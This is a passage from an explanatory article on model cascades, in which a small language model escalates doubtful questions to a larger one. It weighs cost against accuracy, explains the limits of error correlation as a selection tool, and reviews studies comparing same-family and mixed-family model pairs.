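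But A alone is still more accurate than either cascade. The best option depends on the cost of the calls and the cost of a mistake. Suppose the small model costs a tenth of a cent per answer and either large model costs 1 cent.

| Option | Accuracy | Mistakes per 1,000 questions | Cost of calls per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 70% | 300 | $1 |
| Small model, then A | 81% | 190 | $5 |
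| Small model, then B | 84% | 160 | $5 |
| B alone | 83% | 170 | $10 |
| A alone | 85% | 150 | $10 |

The cascade with B is the best choice if a mistake costs between about 3 and 50 cents. It costs $4 more than the small model alone and avoids 140 mistakes, or about 3 cents per mistake avoided. A alone costs $5 more than the cascade with B and avoids another 10 mistakes, or 50 cents each. The small model alone is therefore best below about 3 cents, and A alone is best above 50 cents. At these prices, neither the cascade with A nor B alone is ever the best choice.

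This conclusion depends on price. If B's answers cost 2 cents each, the cascade with B would cost $9. It would be better than A alone only if a mistake cost less than 10 cents, and better than the cascade with A only if a mistake cost more than about 13 cents. These conditions can't both be true, so B would never be worth using.

Escalating the same 400 questions for each pair is a simplification, because the best threshold differs between pairs. Escalating the other 600 as well would raise accuracy by 4 points with A but lower it by 1 point with B, because B misses 90 of those 600 questions and the small model misses only 80.

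The differences are also hard to measure. Suppose A and B both miss 45 of the escalated questions, only A misses another 65, and only B misses another 35. With 500 questions in the test half, the 3-point gap between the two cascades would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The 1-point gap between A alone and the cascade with B is much harder to detect, because reducing its margin of error to 1 point would take about 7,000 test questions. With a smaller sample, the operator would have to treat those two options as equally accurate and choose on cost.

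Choosing the models also requires estimating the cost of a mistake in dollars. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson do this for medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average malpractice payout and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives about $333 per error. That figure covers only the doctor's legal risk, not the harm to the patient, so it is probably much too low. It is still far above the 50 cents at which A alone becomes the best choice.

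### What error correlation is good for

Choosing the two models whose errors have the lowest correlation is not a substitute for this analysis. If we add a third large model, C, to the example and it is 83% accurate like B, and B and C each share 80 errors with the small model, then both have the same error correlation with the small model.

| Large model | Accuracy alone | Error correlation with small model | Ceiling | Escalated questions missed | Cascade's accuracy |
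|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0.40 | 89% | 110 | 81% |
| B | 83% | 0.17 | 92% | 80 | 84% |
| C | 83% | 0.17 | 92% | 120 | 80% |

C's mistakes are concentrated on questions where the small model has low confidence, while B's are spread more evenly. Error correlation doesn't capture this difference because it ignores confidence. An operator who relied on that correlation might replace A with C and lose a point of accuracy.

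Calculating the correlation also requires graded answers from both models to the same questions. Once the operator has these and the small model's confidence scores, calculating the cascade's accuracy directly is just as easy. Correlation is therefore mainly useful for shortlisting, for example when a public leaderboard gives answers to individual questions but no confidence scores, or when a candidate is too expensive to run on the whole sample. Even then, it makes sense to compare only models of similar accuracy.

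Measuring what a set of models can do together has a similar limitation. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlexRouter* that scoring models one at a time leads to redundant sets that fail on the same questions. Their system instead chooses sets by the chance that at least one model is right, which is the ceiling. This suits cases where a user or a checking program picks the right answer afterwards, but a two-model cascade has only its escalation score to choose with. B and C have the same ceiling in the table, so the ceiling can't distinguish between them.

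One study used error correlation to build a cascade. In *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction*, Bombino, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether each of 340 online comments was a personal attack. Half were attacks, according to the majority view of five people. GPT-4o went first, followed by Qwen2.5 7B and then GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers chose the second and third models because their errors had a low correlation with those of the earlier models on the comments still in question. Measuring correlation on those comments is better than measuring it on the whole dataset.

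The cascade made 49 errors, compared with 54 for GPT-5.4 mini alone. A similar cascade for detecting praise brought no improvement. Bombino and colleagues call the results "inconclusive at best", especially since they used the right answers to choose the models and reported the best of several cascades.

However, the escalation rule may be more to blame than the choice of models. The cascade accepted all of GPT-4o's "not an attack" verdicts and sent only its "attack" verdicts, about 93% of which were already right, to the next model. GPT-4o wrongly labelled only 6% of the harmless comments, or about 10, as attacks. It made 55 errors in total, so if both figures come from the same run, about 45 were attacks that it had labelled as harmless. No later model received those, so even one with completely different errors could have corrected few of GPT-4o's mistakes.

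### Choosing the first model

The small model in a cascade has to answer questions and signal which of its answers are doubtful. Zellinger and Thomson found that the second job can matter more. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 as the first stage on the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct, and doubtful questions went to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model.

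Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B on its own, but it was the best first stage because it was better at recognising its own mistakes. When either of the other two models was the first stage, using Qwen3 alone was generally better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents, if waiting time cost nothing. The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B was better than Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios tested, even when a mistake cost $10,000.

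The $10,000 result is weaker than it sounds because the test set had only 250 questions. A single extra mistake would add $40 to the average cost per question, while the calls themselves cost cents, so the comparison depends almost entirely on which system happened to make fewer mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also marked every model's answers. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that this might have made it look better at judging its own answers, though they expect the effect to be small because it was given the official answers.

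Time matters too, because reasoning models are slow. Zellinger and Thomson found that Qwen3 alone was generally better when a mistake cost more than 10 cents. That threshold rose to $10 when they set the cost of waiting at 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when they set it at $10 a minute.

Bouchard's results also suggest that the cheapest model isn't necessarily the best one to start with. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average cost on all five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Bouchard identified the pair that was best at the most budgets, and none of these pairs began with Llama 3.1 8B.

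| Benchmark | First model | Second model | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-oss-20B | yes |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | no |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | GPT-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3 | no |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | no |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-oss-20B | yes |

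The same model can be the better second stage for one task and the better first stage for another. GPT-oss-20B and DeepSeek-V3 each appear in both roles.

These results don't favour either mixed-developer or same-developer pairs. Three of the five pairs combine models from different developers, but so did 24 of the 28 possible pairs, so choosing five at random would have produced about four mixed pairs.

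### Same-family and mixed pairs

A fair test of mixing model families would keep the small model fixed and compare two large models of equal accuracy and price, one from the small model's family and one from another. Few studies directly compare same-family and mixed pairs, even without these controls. Hossen and colleagues paired models only within families, as did *Conformal Cascade* (2026) across four families. Other studies test only mixed pairs.

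*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The small model answered each question five times, and the system escalated the question if the answers varied too much. The table shows the average change in accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with a single answer from the small model.

| Small model | Large model | Same family | Average change, points |
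|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | no | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | yes | +20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | no | +18.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | yes | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | yes | +5.0 |
| SmolLM2 360M | SmolLM2 1.7B | yes | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | yes | −3.0 |

The mixed pairs gained 22.0 points on average and the same-family pairs 6.8. But both mixed pairs used Phi-3.5-mini as the large model, and it was larger than four of the five same-family alternatives. Mudgal attributes the difference to the quality of the large model, and the Qwen results support this. The small Qwen model gained slightly more from escalating to a Qwen model nearly the same size as Phi-3.5-mini than from escalating to Phi-3.5-mini itself. The Gemma pair failed because its small model gave the same wrong answers every time, so the system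 had little basis for escalating.

Even these comparisons are uncertain, because each result comes from only 20 to 50 questions. With 20 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. On one benchmark, the same small Qwen model scored 24%, 15% and 35% before escalation, depending on which large model it was paired with. On another, where guessing between two options would give 50%, the small Qwen and Llama models scored between 0% and 8%. Scores that low suggest the models often failed to answer in the expected format, so some apparent rescues may have only corrected the formatting.

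Pairing models from different families can work. Zhang and colleagues tested a cascade from Ministral 3 8B to Gemma 4 26B that escalated a question when the small model's top two options were close. It escalated about half to two thirds of the questions, and was 0.5 to 1.5 points more accurate than Gemma alone on four of six benchmarks, equal on one and 0.3 points worse on the other. A cascade can beat its large model only on harms, the questions that only the small model gets right. Harms were almost as common here as rescues, the questions that only the large model gets right, because the two models' accuracies were within 3.3 points of each other on every benchmark. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also reports a gain on MMLU from pairing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither result shows that a same-family pair with the same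 accuracies would have done worse.

Models from the same family can also differ in useful ways. Wang and colleagues report that their Qwen cascade beat its large model alone by 0.5 points when it escalated half of the questions, but contradictions in their tables make this figure unreliable.

### Evidence from programming

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, looked at family resemblance in programming. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of five families on two sets of bugs to repair and one set of programs to write. Their Family Advantage Index measures whether a larger model tends to solve the same problems as its smaller relative:

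1. Take the problems that at least one of the five small models solved, but not all of them.
2. Among these, find the problems that one particular small model solved, and calculate the share that its larger relative also solved.
3. Calculate the same share for each of the other four large models.
4. Subtract the average of those four shares from the relative's share, and divide by their standard deviation.

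The index was positive in 11 of 15 combinations of family and benchmark, but it ranged from +2.20 for Qwen3 to −8.49 for CodeLlama. Part of this variation probably reflects ability rather than family. The larger Qwen3 model solved the most problems on the benchmark where the index was +2.20, so it would have done well on almost any selection of those problems. The larger CodeLlama model solved the fewest on the benchmark where the index was −8.49. Dividing by a standard deviation based on only four models can also produce extreme values.

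The index covers only half of what matters for a cascade. A large model that solves most of what its small relative solves will cause few harms, but the index doesn't measure rescues because it leaves out the problems the small model failed to solve.

The study's counts of unique solutions are easier to interpret. On Defects4J, a set of 525 bugs from real Java projects, the best model fixed 112 and all ten models together fixed 205, or 83% more. The larger CodeLlama model fixed only 47, but five of these were bugs no other large model fixed. Adding the five small models to the five large ones raised the total from 181 to 205. Some of the gain from combining models comes from extra attempts, since each model had ten tries at every bug and all ten together had 100.

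Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tried all 45 pairs of models, taking half of the ten attempts from each. On Defects4J, 17 pairs fixed fewer bugs than their better member did alone. The worst pair, the smaller CodeLlama model and the larger DeepSeek model, lost 15 fixes. The two best models on that benchmark, the larger DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, gained 22 together. When the researchers chose the ten attempts to be as varied as possible, every pair fixed more bugs than its better member. But a bug counted as fixed if any of the ten attempts passed the tests, so a cascade that returns a single answer without testing it shouldn't be expected to gain this much.

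### Evidence from checking answers

There is also evidence from models that check each other's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more accurate a model's answers would become if it kept trying until a second model accepted one. The gain was largest when the checker came from another family, smaller when it was a different model from the same family, and smallest when the model checked itself. The gain also shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

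This supports mixing families when one model reads and judges the other's answer. It is only indirect evidence for a cascade, where the large model usually answers the question without seeing the small model's attempt. The study also defines families narrowly, counting Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although they come from the same developer.

### Weighing the two options

The reasons for choosing both models from one family are mostly practical. The two models are likely to accept the same prompts and return answers in the same format, and the operator deals with only one supplier. The small model may also be better because it learned from the large one, as in the particle-physics experiment. That benefit matters most to an operator who escalates rarely. Burleigh's Claude cascade shows that a same-family pair can save a lot of money with little or no loss of accuracy.

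Considering several model families helps mainly by giving a larger choice of models. On Hossen and colleagues' topic-classification test, the most accurate small model was Qwen3 1.7B, at 75.3%, and the most accurate large one was Gemma 3 4B, at 86.2%. A rule that both models must come from the same family would exclude this pair, which Hossen and colleagues did not test together. Mixing families may also reduce shared errors, but the size of the reduction varies.

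Josef Chen's measurements suggest that choosing models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly on average. With the running example's error rates, moving from the average error correlation within families to the average between them would remove about 4 to 11 shared errors per 1,000 questions, depending on the benchmark. Choosing a large model that is one percentage point less accurate could cancel that benefit. These figures are averages over many pairs, so a particular pair may do much better or worse.

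A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. General language models repeated most of the confident mistakes made by Jev, a classifier that writes no text. Specialised training can make a model's errors different, as it did for the image classifier trained mostly on images of dogs, but it also makes the specialist worse on some subjects.

A sensible list of candidates therefore includes the strongest models at each price from several developers, plus a model from the same family as each promising small model. If a mixed pair and a same-family pair are equally accurate within the margin of error and cost about the same, it is reasonable to choose whichever is simpler to run.
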